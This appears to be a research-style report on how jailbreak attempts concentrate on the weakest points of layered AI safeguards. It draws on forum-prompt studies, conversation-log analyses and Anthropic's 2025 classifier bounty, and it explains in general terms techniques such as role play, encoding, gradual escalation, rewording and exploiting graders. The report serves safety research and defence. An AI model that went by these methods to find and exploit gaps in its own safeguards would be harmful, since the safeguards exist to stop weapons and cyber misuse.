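# How adversarial users concentrate jailbreak attempts on the weakest points of deployed AI safeguards

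## How layered safeguards work and why attackers look for the weakest part

Companies that offer large language models to the public forbid some uses, such as getting help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer systems. They enforce these bans with several kinds of safeguards: training the model to refuse, running automated filters, limiting who may use which product, monitoring use, and closing accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past the safeguards and obtains output the provider meant to block. People who attempt jailbreaks usually try several routes, find one that works, and return to it, rather than spreading their effort evenly over everything a provider forbids. A system's weakest point therefore matters more against them than its average performance, but many of the figures providers publish are averages.

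A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold for "most". The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes how Anthropic protects its Claude models against weapons misuse, treats universality as a matter of degree. It considers universality alongside how much of the model's ability survives the jailbreak. A technique that unblocks every topic is of little use to an attacker if it makes the model's answers vague or wrong.

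An adaptive attacker changes each attempt based on how the system answered the last one. The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, on which it succeeds. These two rates can differ widely. An attacker who needs twenty attempts for each of ten requests has succeeded on 5% of the attempts and 100% of the requests. Safeguards can also make the opposite error, called a false positive, by flagging or blocking a harmless request.

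### One request on its way through the system

Before a user asks a chat model a forbidden question about a toxin, the provider has already decided what that account may do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exemptions from some filters for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. These checks use identity and history rather than the question itself, and they fail when an unauthorised person has a trusted user's credentials. This is presumably why Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked access keys.

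The question then goes to an input classifier, a smaller automated system that flags requests that look harmful. A flagged request may be blocked, checked further, or only logged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a two-stage monitor that scans the messages in a conversation. A fast classifier decides only whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. A slower model, trained to reason about the policy, examines whatever the fast one passes on and blocks high-risk responses. The slower model therefore doesn't have to process most of the traffic, but a message about biology never reaches it if the fast classifier fails to recognise the topic.

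Training also cannot fully prepare input classifiers, because a request can take any number of forms. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a proposal for minimum security standards, lists what these filters should cover beyond plain text: common encodings, structured data, text inside images, and harmful intent that a user spreads over several turns of a conversation.

If no filter stops the question, the model itself may refuse, because its developer trained it to. The model can see the whole conversation and usually has far more capacity than a filter to work out what the user wants. But the user also addresses the model directly, and Anthropic describes jailbreaks as prompts that in effect persuade it to disregard its constraints. The refusal therefore depends on the same judgement the attacker is trying to influence. OpenAI has added activation classifiers at this stage, which monitor patterns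 in the model's internal computation instead of its words. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system holds back the text while a separate check decides whether the answer may continue.

An output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. This gives it an advantage, because a useful answer normally has to contain the forbidden content, however well the user disguised the question. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter guarding a set of secret values leaked none of them in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually broke. That was a favourable case, because the filter only had to compare each response with a fixed list. There is no such list for harmful advice, and a classifier that must judge meaning can miss an answer that is disguised or split into small, innocent-looking pieces.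 The input classifier makes up for some of this weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper behind Anthropic's filters, uses it to catch prompts that try to circumvent the output classifier, since a request to disguise the answer is visible in the prompt.

Monitoring software or a human reviewer may later go through the logs. As Anthropic explains, offline monitors can use slower and better models because no user is waiting for them. However, they cannot intervene immediately in a specific case, and rules on privacy and data retention limit what they may examine. Because offline monitors can analyze many requests together, they are well suited to looking for patterns of probing. A finding leads to a ban, an account restriction or a repair to the filters, but by then the user may already have the answer.

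A provider could narrow all of these gaps by blocking more requests, and some deliberately block a margin of requests that are probably harmless. This makes the product less useful to ordinary users. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested one such filter in front of a language model. The filter stopped 517 prompts from a standard set of harmful requests, but it also stopped 24 harmless prompts from a set designed to provoke needless refusals. The model on its own refused another three from that second set. Gaps remain because no provider can turn every safeguard up to the maximum and keep the product usable.

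### The kinds of gap

Some safeguards cover only certain topics. When Anthropic introduced real-time classifiers for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, they covered only biological weapons, and other subjects relied on older protections. Even within a covered domain, some questions are easier to get answered than others. Anthropic lists this among the limits of its evidence, because its tests overstate the protection if a real attacker needs only the easier questions.

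A filter that does well on plain English may do worse on a less common language, an encoding or a table. A single layer can also stop one style of attack completely and be useless against another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. One safeguard, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, blocked all of the hundred prompts that contained a machine-generated string of odd characters, but none of the hundred that an attack algorithm had composed from fluent sentences.

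The same model may also be easier to misuse through one product or access route than through another. OpenAI's monitor for agents that exceed their instructions does not run on one of the company's APIs. On another, the monitor cannot link requests that lack a lasting conversation identifier, so it can raise an alert about them but cannot pause the work. A separate system handles misuse by people, but a missing identifier would hamper any safeguard that depends on conversation history.

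Attackers can also exploit a less technical gap, an unclear line in the provider's policy. Much knowledge in biology and computer security is dual use, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. Someone who wants to attack a system can ask for the same vulnerability research as someone who wants to repair it, and can do so without lying. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. An attacker who finds all of one provider's routes too difficult can also take the request to another provider, which the first provider cannot prevent.

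### Why an average block rate misleads

OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the figure doesn't show whether the remaining 8.5% are spread across all kinds of request or concentrated in a few, which matters a great deal to an attacker.

Some arithmetic shows how different. Call the probability that a single try gets past the safeguards p. If the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the probability of at least one success is

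1 − (1 − p)^n.

A hypothetical provider forbids ten types of request. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of bypassing the safeguards on nine of the types and a 5% chance on the tenth, for an average of 0.59%. An attacker who makes ten attempts on each type has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^90 × 0.95^10). Making all hundred attempts on the weak type raises that chance to about 99% (1 − 0.95^100), while making them all on one strong type lowers it to about 10%.

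The average correctly predicts the chance of success for someone who picks a type at random for each try. With p at 0.59% and n at 100, the formula again gives about 45%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) states the general result that if each try uses a freshly drawn request, every try has the same overall chance of success, equal to the mean. But attackers with a specific aim don't choose requests at random. The average can also make the wrong repairs look effective. If the provider reduces the bypass probability of the nine strong types from 0.1% to zero, the average falls to 0.50%, but the informed attacker still gets through 99% of the time. Halving the weak type's bypass probability instead lowers the average to 0.34% and that attacker's chance of success to 92%.

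The example assumes that the attacker knows which type is weak. Without that knowledge, concentrating the tries is a mistake. Putting all hundred into one type picked at random has only about a 19% chance of success, compared with 45% for spreading them, because nine times in ten the chosen type is a strong one. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) measured this sort of unevenness on real models. For any single jailbreaking prompt, the chance that every try failed fell exponentially with the number of tries. The average over all prompts improved more slowly in most cases, because on some prompts a single try almost never worked.

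So the attacker has to search for the weak type. In the ten-type example, random tries produce a first success after about 170 attempts on average, and with 85% probability that success comes from the weak type. After that, each further success from the weak type takes about 20 attempts. Most of the effort goes into the search, and an attacker who hears about the weak type from someone else can skip it.

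The formula also wrongly assumes that attempts are independent. If a 5% success rate means that one phrasing in twenty always works and the rest never do, repeating a single phrasing a hundred times still gives only a 5% chance of success, far less than the formula predicts. Real systems fall between this case and full independence, because language models choose their words partly at random and may answer a request they refused earlier. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% under a check that looked only for expressions of refusal. The rate was 50% when another model judged the content of the answers, and 42% in an informal reading by people. Many of the apparent successes were therefore useless, but one refusal did not guarantee that the model would refuse the same request again. For an adaptive attacker,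 the formula may instead understate the danger, because what the attacker learns from each failure may raise the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

Account bans reduce n, the number of tries. If the provider closes an account after ten failed tries, the attacker's chance of success falls from 99% to 40% on the weak type, and to 1% on a strong type. With ten accounts, the chance on the weak type returns to 99%. A ban's value therefore depends on how hard new accounts are to get and on whether the provider recognises the same person behind them.

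An attacker may also need more than one success to do harm. Anthropic expects that a non-expert who wanted to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Thirty successes would take about 600 tries on the weak type and 30,000 on a strong one, so the more answers an attacker needs, the stronger the incentive to use the weak type and the more time monitoring has to catch the attacker. The weak type must still produce answers the attacker can use. An attacker can pick whichever of ten phrasings of a question works best, but can't pick only the easiest of ten topics if the project needs several of them, which is why providers particularly worry about universal jailbreaks.

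A better measure would credit the defender only if it withstood every attempt in the series. OpenAI uses such a measure for multi-turn conversations, counting the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attacks of a given budget. The company applies this test to the model alone, without the classifiers used in deployment. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that measure different things. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing the number and arrangement of attempts was enough to reverse the ranking of two attacks.

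A detector can block many attacks and still add almost no protection. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model that refuses more readily, a detector that reads the model's internal states blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. Hardly any of those 514 would have obtained a harmful answer without the detector.

### Alternatives, and layers in sequence

An attacker needs only one of the ten request types to work, so the chance of getting through is at least as high as the chance with the weakest type. A single request, however, has to pass several layers in sequence, and its chance of passing them all is at most the chance of passing the strongest. A weak layer in a sequence mostly wastes computing power and blocks harmless requests, but a weakly protected request type lets attackers avoid the stronger protections on the others. Attackers therefore look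 for the route with the weakest combination of layers, such as a product without an output classifier or a topic for which nobody trained one.

Engineers speak of defence in depth, or of the Swiss cheese model, a name that *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on safeguards for open models, traces to the safety literature of 1990. Every slice has holes, and the stack holds as long as the holes do not line up. For two layers that face the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed write the condition out. If the first lets an attack through with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, both fail with probability

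p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two layers that each let 10% through admit 1% together if ρ is zero. At a correlation of 0.5 they admit 5.5%, and if they always fail on the same inputs they admit 10%, no less than one layer alone.

Layers fail together when they share a weakness. Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to miss the same unusual phrasing, and a vague clause in the policy will cause errors in both the refusal training and the filter. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to fail on the same inputs, though the system card includes no measurement of how well this works.

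Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this on their small open models by attacking each safeguard separately and comparing which of a hundred harmful requests got past each one. Excluding the strongest safeguard, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, they found considerable overlap, but no more than between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. For Vicuna, 71% of the overlap disappeared once they accounted for how easily each request succeeded without a safeguard. Some requests succeeded easily whichever safeguard was in place, which suggests that a topic poorly protected by one layer can be poorly protected by every layer.

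The researchers then attacked the assembled system. Without the strong classifier, the six remaining layers together let through 57.3% of requests, compared with the 47.3% that had got past all six when each was tested separately. The best single layer of the six let through 64.7%, so adding the other five reduced the rate by about seven percentage points. All seven layers together refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, whereas the separate measurements had pointed to 60%. The strong classifier provided nearly all the protection, letting through 3% of attacks. But it let through 19% when the researchers switched to an attacking model that rewrote the request itself into something innocuous, although this attacker had only a thirtieth of the search budget. Both target models are small and old, and the study provides no direct evidence about commercial systems. Its results do give good reason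 to distrust any estimate that multiplies the failure rates of separate layers.

Even independent layers protect less if the attacker can tell which of them blocked an attempt. If two layers each let through 10% of attempts, an attacker who learns only whether an attempt succeeded needs about a hundred tries on average to pass both. An attacker who learns which layer blocked the request, and can keep the part of the prompt that already works, may need only ten tries per layer. OpenAI gave four private testing firms this kind of feedback on Astra's safeguards and says it let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary access would have. OpenAI reports that none of the four found a jailbreak that met its severity criteria. Its own automated searches, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that elicited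 help with developing exploits, and OpenAI says it has added mitigations for them.

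## How jailbreak prompts were shared and refined in online communities

An attacker who copies a working jailbreak can skip the search for a weak point, and in 2023 copying was easy. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began posting jailbreak prompts on the forum site Reddit and the chat service Discord. A typical prompt was a block of text with a blank at the end for a question the model would otherwise refuse. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) believe that most jailbreaks in circulation were universal prompts of this sort, which people could share and reuse.

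### A year of posted prompts

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the main record of this period. It gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in fourteen places: three subreddits, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. It counted a prompt as a jailbreak if the poster had tagged it as one or put it in a forum for jailbreaks, so the 1,405 jailbreaks it identified rest mostly on the posters' own word. Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly. Piet and colleagues, who reused part of the collection, nevertheless called its labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand.

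Shen and colleagues looked for variants of the same prompt by measuring the edit distance between every pair of prompts, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, then ran an algorithm that found 131 densely linked groups. The paper calls these groups "communities", but "families" is clearer because the members are texts, not people.

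About 91% of the prompt families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families in two places over 42 days. For the eleven larger families, the average was 24 accounts in seven places over 208 days. One of the oldest families, which gave the paper its title, asks the model to play a character who isn't bound by any rules. It first appeared on a subreddit on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other subreddits and on Discord about a month later. A second family combined the same idea with several other tricks, and its prompts were about twice as long.

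Shen and colleagues suggest that prompts spread because they worked, but their tests only partly support this. They tried 55 prompts from the eleven large families and 129 from the small ones on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and measured how often it answered forbidden questions. The average was 68.5% for the large families and 64.4% for the small ones, compared with 41.0% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Highly effective prompts were more common in the large families, where 67% of prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with 39% in the small families. But 16 of the 129 prompts from small families had success rates above 95%, and a provider that monitored only the popular prompts would have missed them.

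### Who posted and who copied

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept posting and revising prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account, on Discord, shared 36 prompts across three servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Most of the jailbreak prompts in the collection came from outside the small core of persistent posters. The 28 accounts in that core posted nine prompts each, or about 250 in total, which is 18% of the collection. One-time posters contributed roughly 45%. Most people on Reddit also post only once. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of the largest ChatGPT subreddit, found an average of 1.53 posts per poster, with a median of one. Accounts in the jailbreak collection averaged about 1.6 prompts each. Neither average measures authorship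 exactly, because an account may not represent one person and people may post prompts they didn't write. The people using the 28 accounts were still revising prompts months later, when most other posters had left.

Copying jailbreak prompts was probably more concentrated than writing them. On JailbreakChat, one of the three websites, users upvoted prompts that worked and downvoted those that failed, and the site listed the most popular first. Piet and colleagues used archived vote counts to simulate which jailbreaks a chatbot would have received on each day of 2023. In their data, a detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. The detector got worse, but only slowly, which suggests that people kept using much the same jailbreaks. However, the simulation assumes that use followed votes, and votes are only a rough guide to what people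 typed into ChatGPT.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. Many of the jailbreak prompts in the logs were exact copies of texts circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times in all, and one of them accounted for 40% of those uses.

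The "Do Anything Now" prompt had the most users, 531 counted by internet address, but it worked on only 15.8% of uses, and each address used it about four times on average. The most frequently used prompt had only 211 users, but it worked on 61.8% of uses, and each address used it about 18 times. This is consistent with people trying the famous prompt, giving up on it and settling on something that worked. The prompt with the highest success rate, 71.2%, doesn't fit this pattern as well, since it had only about six uses per address. The measure of success is also crude, because Zhao and colleagues counted a use as successful when an automatic tool flagged the reply as toxic. A calmly worded answer about fraud would probably count as a failure. This may understate how well "Do Anything Now" worked, because people could attach it to any kind of question.

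### From forums to prompt websites

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. FlowGPT, a site where users publish and tag prompts, accounts for 405 of the 1,405 prompts collected. Websites had previously been the last place a new jailbreak appeared, on average 23 days after it was first posted on Reddit or Discord. By mid-2023, some new families of jailbreaks were appearing only on FlowGPT. Users there had begun to package prompts with a model, so others could use a jailbreak without copying the text.

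Part of this migration may reflect where the researchers looked. They followed a fixed list of sources, and three of their six Discord servers produced no prompts after September 2023. The data would look the same if the members had moved to servers that no public directory listed. There is some evidence of secrecy. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, and its users had explicitly asked one another not to repost the prompts publicly for fear of detection.

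### Which topics gave way

Shen and colleagues' main test covered thirteen kinds of request that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited at the time. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each kind and checked the questions by hand. They then put each question to six models five times with each of the 55 prompts from the large families. Across the six models, the prompts succeeded most often on political lobbying (85.5% of answers), legal opinion (79.4%) and pornography (76.1%).

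These three topics were weak before anyone used a jailbreak. The results for GPT-3.5, as the share of forbidden questions that it answered, show the difference:

| Topic | Asked directly | Average jailbreak prompt | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Pornography | 76.7% | 83.8% | 99.3% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
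| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| All thirteen topics | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

OpenAI's policy prohibited automated lobbying, but the model hardly enforced the rule. Jailbreak prompts lowered the success rate on that topic because some set up personas so specific that the model declined to write campaign emails in character. Jailbreaks mattered for fraud, malware and other illegal activity, which the model normally refused. The average prompt left large differences between topics, but those differences almost vanished with the most effective prompt, shown in the last column. An attacker who had found that prompt had little reason to look for a weak topic, so in 2023 it was more useful to find and share techniques.

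People mostly sought sexual content, a narrower range than the list of prohibited topics. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged were sexual. The tool looks for such things as sexual content, hate and violence, so it would miss many polite requests for help with a crime. But the names of the jailbreak prompts also suggest a focus on sexual content. At least three of the seven most prominent prompts have names that refer to it, and those three make up about two-thirds of the uses. In a Korean example, *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a tendency among users of a social chatbot to start sexual conversations or try to "tame" the bot. Its 609 test prompts were built from jailbreak attempts that users had posted to a forum themselves. It is unclear from the logs whether people concentrated on sexual content because the safeguards there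 were weak or because they wanted it.

### After the patch of November 2023

Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate of prompts from the large families was 68.5% on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version. The November version still answered forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak about as often as before, so OpenAI had apparently not made the model stricter about the topics. It even refused to do a simple sum when the sum followed one of the old jailbreak prompts. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts.

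When jailbreak prompts are shared publicly, providers can read them too and release updates that block them. One such update didn't hold up well against small changes of wording, which brought the average success rate back up to between 27% and 39%. An attacker usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original prompt. Obscure prompts also survived the update better than famous ones. The best prompt from the small prompt families still succeeded on 86.7% of questions, compared with 47.7% for the best from the large families.

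Later tests suggest that old, widely shared jailbreak prompts have lost most of their effectiveness. *PrompTrend* (2025), which collected jailbreaks from online platforms as they appeared, reports success rates of 2.8% for those from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. The models and tests differ from those of 2023, so the drop from 68.5% does not measure progress. In the spring of 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) found that ChatGPT frequently refused prompts containing well-known jailbreak phrases, but gave substantive help with 33 of 55 surveillance tasks requested in plain language, without a jailbreak. With other jailbreak techniques, on a different set of tasks, it helped with 40 of 55. Hussain and Vincent had adjusted their requests after a pilot, so these figures do not estimate how ChatGPT treats such requests in general. As with the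 2023 lobbying result, a user can get prohibited or doubtful help without a jailbreak where the safeguards barely cover a topic.

The platforms where people share jailbreaks have also changed. The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. It had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology site. The Star (2025), citing a WIRED investigation, describes what is apparently the same forum as a hub for getting Google's Gemini to alter photographs of clothed women so that they appeared in bikinis. Discord remained important, as the first known source of 42.9% of the jailbreaks in *PrompTrend*. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports that the research firm Open Measures found that people discover techniques on 4chan, develop them together on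 Discord, sell on Telegram and use X for promotion, though the firm's researcher calls his view of X a subjective interpretation.

### Attempts in later conversation logs

Studies of public logs have found mixed evidence that jailbreak attempts still cluster by technique. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) extracted jailbreak tactics from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public set of a million conversations. Role play, fictional characters and coded language were among the most common themes, but the most frequent groups of tactics made up only a small part of the total. People seem to share a few general ideas and carry them out in many different ways. However, some prompts in WildChat were exact copies, which a filter could match word for word.

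*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) found a similar preference in an authorised red-teaming challenge. Most attempts combined several techniques. Among those that used only one, the most common was presenting the request as part of a harmless context, which 36 people used 51 times. Two other techniques, one based on wording and one that introduced harmful material gradually, had more successes in fewer uses. But the harmless context was the only technique that succeeded at least once on all nine tasks, which may be why so many people chose it.

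In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) examined the largest collection, 2.2 million conversations from six datasets. They report that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversation and did not become more complex over time, and they conclude that there is no endless arms race. These claims are hard to accept because they counted a conversation as an attempt whenever the user's side scored above a threshold for toxic language. An insult could count under this definition, while a polite and elaborate request for malware would not. Shen and colleagues studied texts that people had posted as jailbreaks and found them one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts.

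Recent public research offers little evidence on how jailbreak attempts cluster by user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a later and larger release of WildChat, which, like the earlier one, identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses, and found that automated bulk requests distort the data from the later months. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) removed conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit before sampling. Both studies had other aims, and because of these limits, the counts from 2023 and 2024 remain the best public evidence on how often the same people return to the same jailbreak.

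Those counts come from unusual users. Everyone in WildChat had agreed to let strangers read their conversations, which would presumably deter anyone planning a serious crime. They also needed no account, so they had none to lose and may have tried more jailbreaks than they would have on ChatGPT itself. Piet and colleagues say providers' own traffic would give the most accurate test, but privacy restrictions prevent outside researchers from using it. The forum posts record only what people chose to share, not what they tried. Neither kind of data includes someone who keeps a working technique private and uses it on an ordinary paid account.

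## Anthropic's 2025 bounty and public challenge

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. This can reveal jailbreaks that never appear on public forums, and the company's logs also record failed attempts. Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers in a private bounty, announced in 2024, and then in a week-long public demonstration in February 2025. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the private bounty, but a team of two found one in the public demonstration. In both tests, some participants also made progress by exploiting the scoring or the surrounding software instead of the classifiers.

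### How the classifiers worked

The name comes from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the example of a list that allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how the team turned such a list into training data. They had a language model that had not been trained to refuse write questions about each item and then answer them. They removed accidental refusals and created more examples by translating the rest, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic could therefore cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples, without waiting for examples of real misuse to accumulate.

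Including examples of allowed content improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because it taught them where the boundary lay. The allowed list for the chemical weapons version includes phishing scams and fake identity cards, since that version was meant to catch only chemical weapons content.

One classifier read the user's input, and another read the model's answer as it appeared. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, the output classifier estimated

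p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ),

where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far and y = 1 means that the complete answer will be harmful. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. It could not take back what the user had already read, so the classifier had to recognise a harmful answer early. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues trained it on its errors at every position in the text, not just at the end. When they later tested an improved version on 10,000 attacks, the system stopped too late in 117 cases.

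That improved version needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. It raised the share of refused conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The effect was larger for chemistry. The classifiers blocked another 3.4% of harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, and their false positive rate on a set of very difficult chemistry questions was 26%. With the classifiers, the attack success rate on synthetic jailbreak prompts fell from 86% to 4.4%.

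The private bounty tested an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial general assistant. The modest overhead was measured on a later system, although summaries often present it alongside the bounty result.

### The private bounty

About 800 people applied. Anthropic used its Claude 3 Opus model to score most applicants on effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people through HackerOne, a bug bounty company. Of these, 183 met the paper's definition of active, which was at least 15 queries and at least three blocks by the classifiers. Over two months, participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was built. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered.

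Anthropic had thousands of outputs to check, so it automated the decision about whether each one answered the question. For each question, Sharma and colleagues generated several answers from a model without safeguards and made a rubric of the details that recurred in them. A grading model counted how many of these details appeared in a participant's output, which passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. On one question about extracting a plant toxin, the rubric had twelve items and the unguarded model averaged 9.2, so five items were enough to pass. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

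Participants submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic excluded 28, mostly because they were not applicable or attacked the wrong subject. None of the other 85 answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard that required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six by combining reports.

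One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to an error in the software that delivered the answers. The error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the text, and a real attacker could still have used what leaked.

The questions varied widely in difficulty. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest, while more than thirty contained an answer to the easiest. A single technique had to get answers to all ten, so success depended largely on the hardest question. Willison (2025) objected to this goal on his blog, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic chose the goal with non-experts in mind, so it does not account for a specialist who needs help with only one step.

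### What the participants exploited

In a survey during the bounty, participants reported raising harmful subjects gradually over several turns, setting up role play, encoding their requests, putting text inside images and splitting harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts. Some also used other language models to develop their attacks.

The highest-scoring reports were less varied and relied mostly on two strategies. One was to reword a harmful question until it sounded harmless, often by replacing a dangerous term with a vaguer category. The other was to get a very long answer, which was likely to include more of the rubric's details simply because of its length.

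Many well-known techniques were missing from the successful attempts, including many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying, and the "God-Mode" jailbreak, a template published online. Both work on models without classifiers but leave the harmful request in plain view, so their absence suggests that the classifiers were good at recognising undisguised harmful requests. The absence of well-known techniques doesn't show that participants avoided them. Participants commonly tried older "Do Anything Now" templates, for example, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts used each technique.

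Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants mainly exploited the rubric grading rather than getting around the defences. They write that "attackers tend to target a system's weakest component", which they took to be the evaluation in this case. They cite two submissions on the plant-toxin question. The first combined the answers to four prompts. Two answers matched nothing in the rubric, and the other two described general laboratory methods that happened to include five of the twelve items, just enough to pass. The second submission used one reworded question that mentioned neither the toxin nor the plant. Its answer scored eight, almost as high as the unguarded model's average answer, but the researchers judged it much less useful for making the toxin.

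Because the grader was lenient, the nine reports that answered more than six questions were probably not all near misses, since some of their answers may have been useless. The leniency also makes the absence of a universal jailbreak more convincing, because nobody reached ten answers even with lenient grading. But time spent collecting rubric points took away from the search for ways to get truly harmful answers past the classifiers, so the estimate of more than 3,000 hours spent working for the bounty overstates how hard participants tested the safeguards.

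Exploiting the grader is also difficult to separate from defeating the classifiers. Most reports used reworded questions to get past the input classifier, and the same rewording produced the vague answers that satisfied the rubric. Whether this counts as a failure of the safeguard depends on what the reader can do with the answer. A beginner would gain little from a general account of laboratory methods, while a trained chemist might know which parts applied. Sharma and colleagues read the reports by hand and found "many" such answers but give no count, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the passing answers were useless. Anthropic had designed both the classifiers and the grader.

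A further experiment offers some numerical support for the researchers' reading. They took a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty and ran them on several versions of the system, again counting an answer as a success if it reached half the detail of the unguarded model:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
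| With the input classifier added | 2% |
| With both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even with no safeguards, about 84% of the prompts would have failed, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to avoid the classifiers, according to the paper. Some prompts may also have been opening moves or experiments not meant to obtain an answer. If the paper's explanation is right, the classifiers protected the model in a way that a count of blocked requests would miss, by pushing participants towards questions so altered that the answers were of little use. In that case, the classifiers' strength also partly explains the attention to the grader, because participants who could not get the forbidden answer could still be paid for something that resembled it.

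### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. The demonstration had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. An automated grader checked whether each answer contained enough of the detail found in an unguarded model's answer.

In its announcement, Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, but these figures cover only the people who passed at least one level. Across the whole challenge, 13,960 users made more than 800,000 chats over an estimated 10,000 hours or more. The 339 were 2.4% of the users but accounted for more than a third of the chats and the time. They spent about eleven hours each on average, compared with roughly half an hour for everyone else. Part of this difference is a selection effect, since people who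 keep trying are more likely to pass a level.

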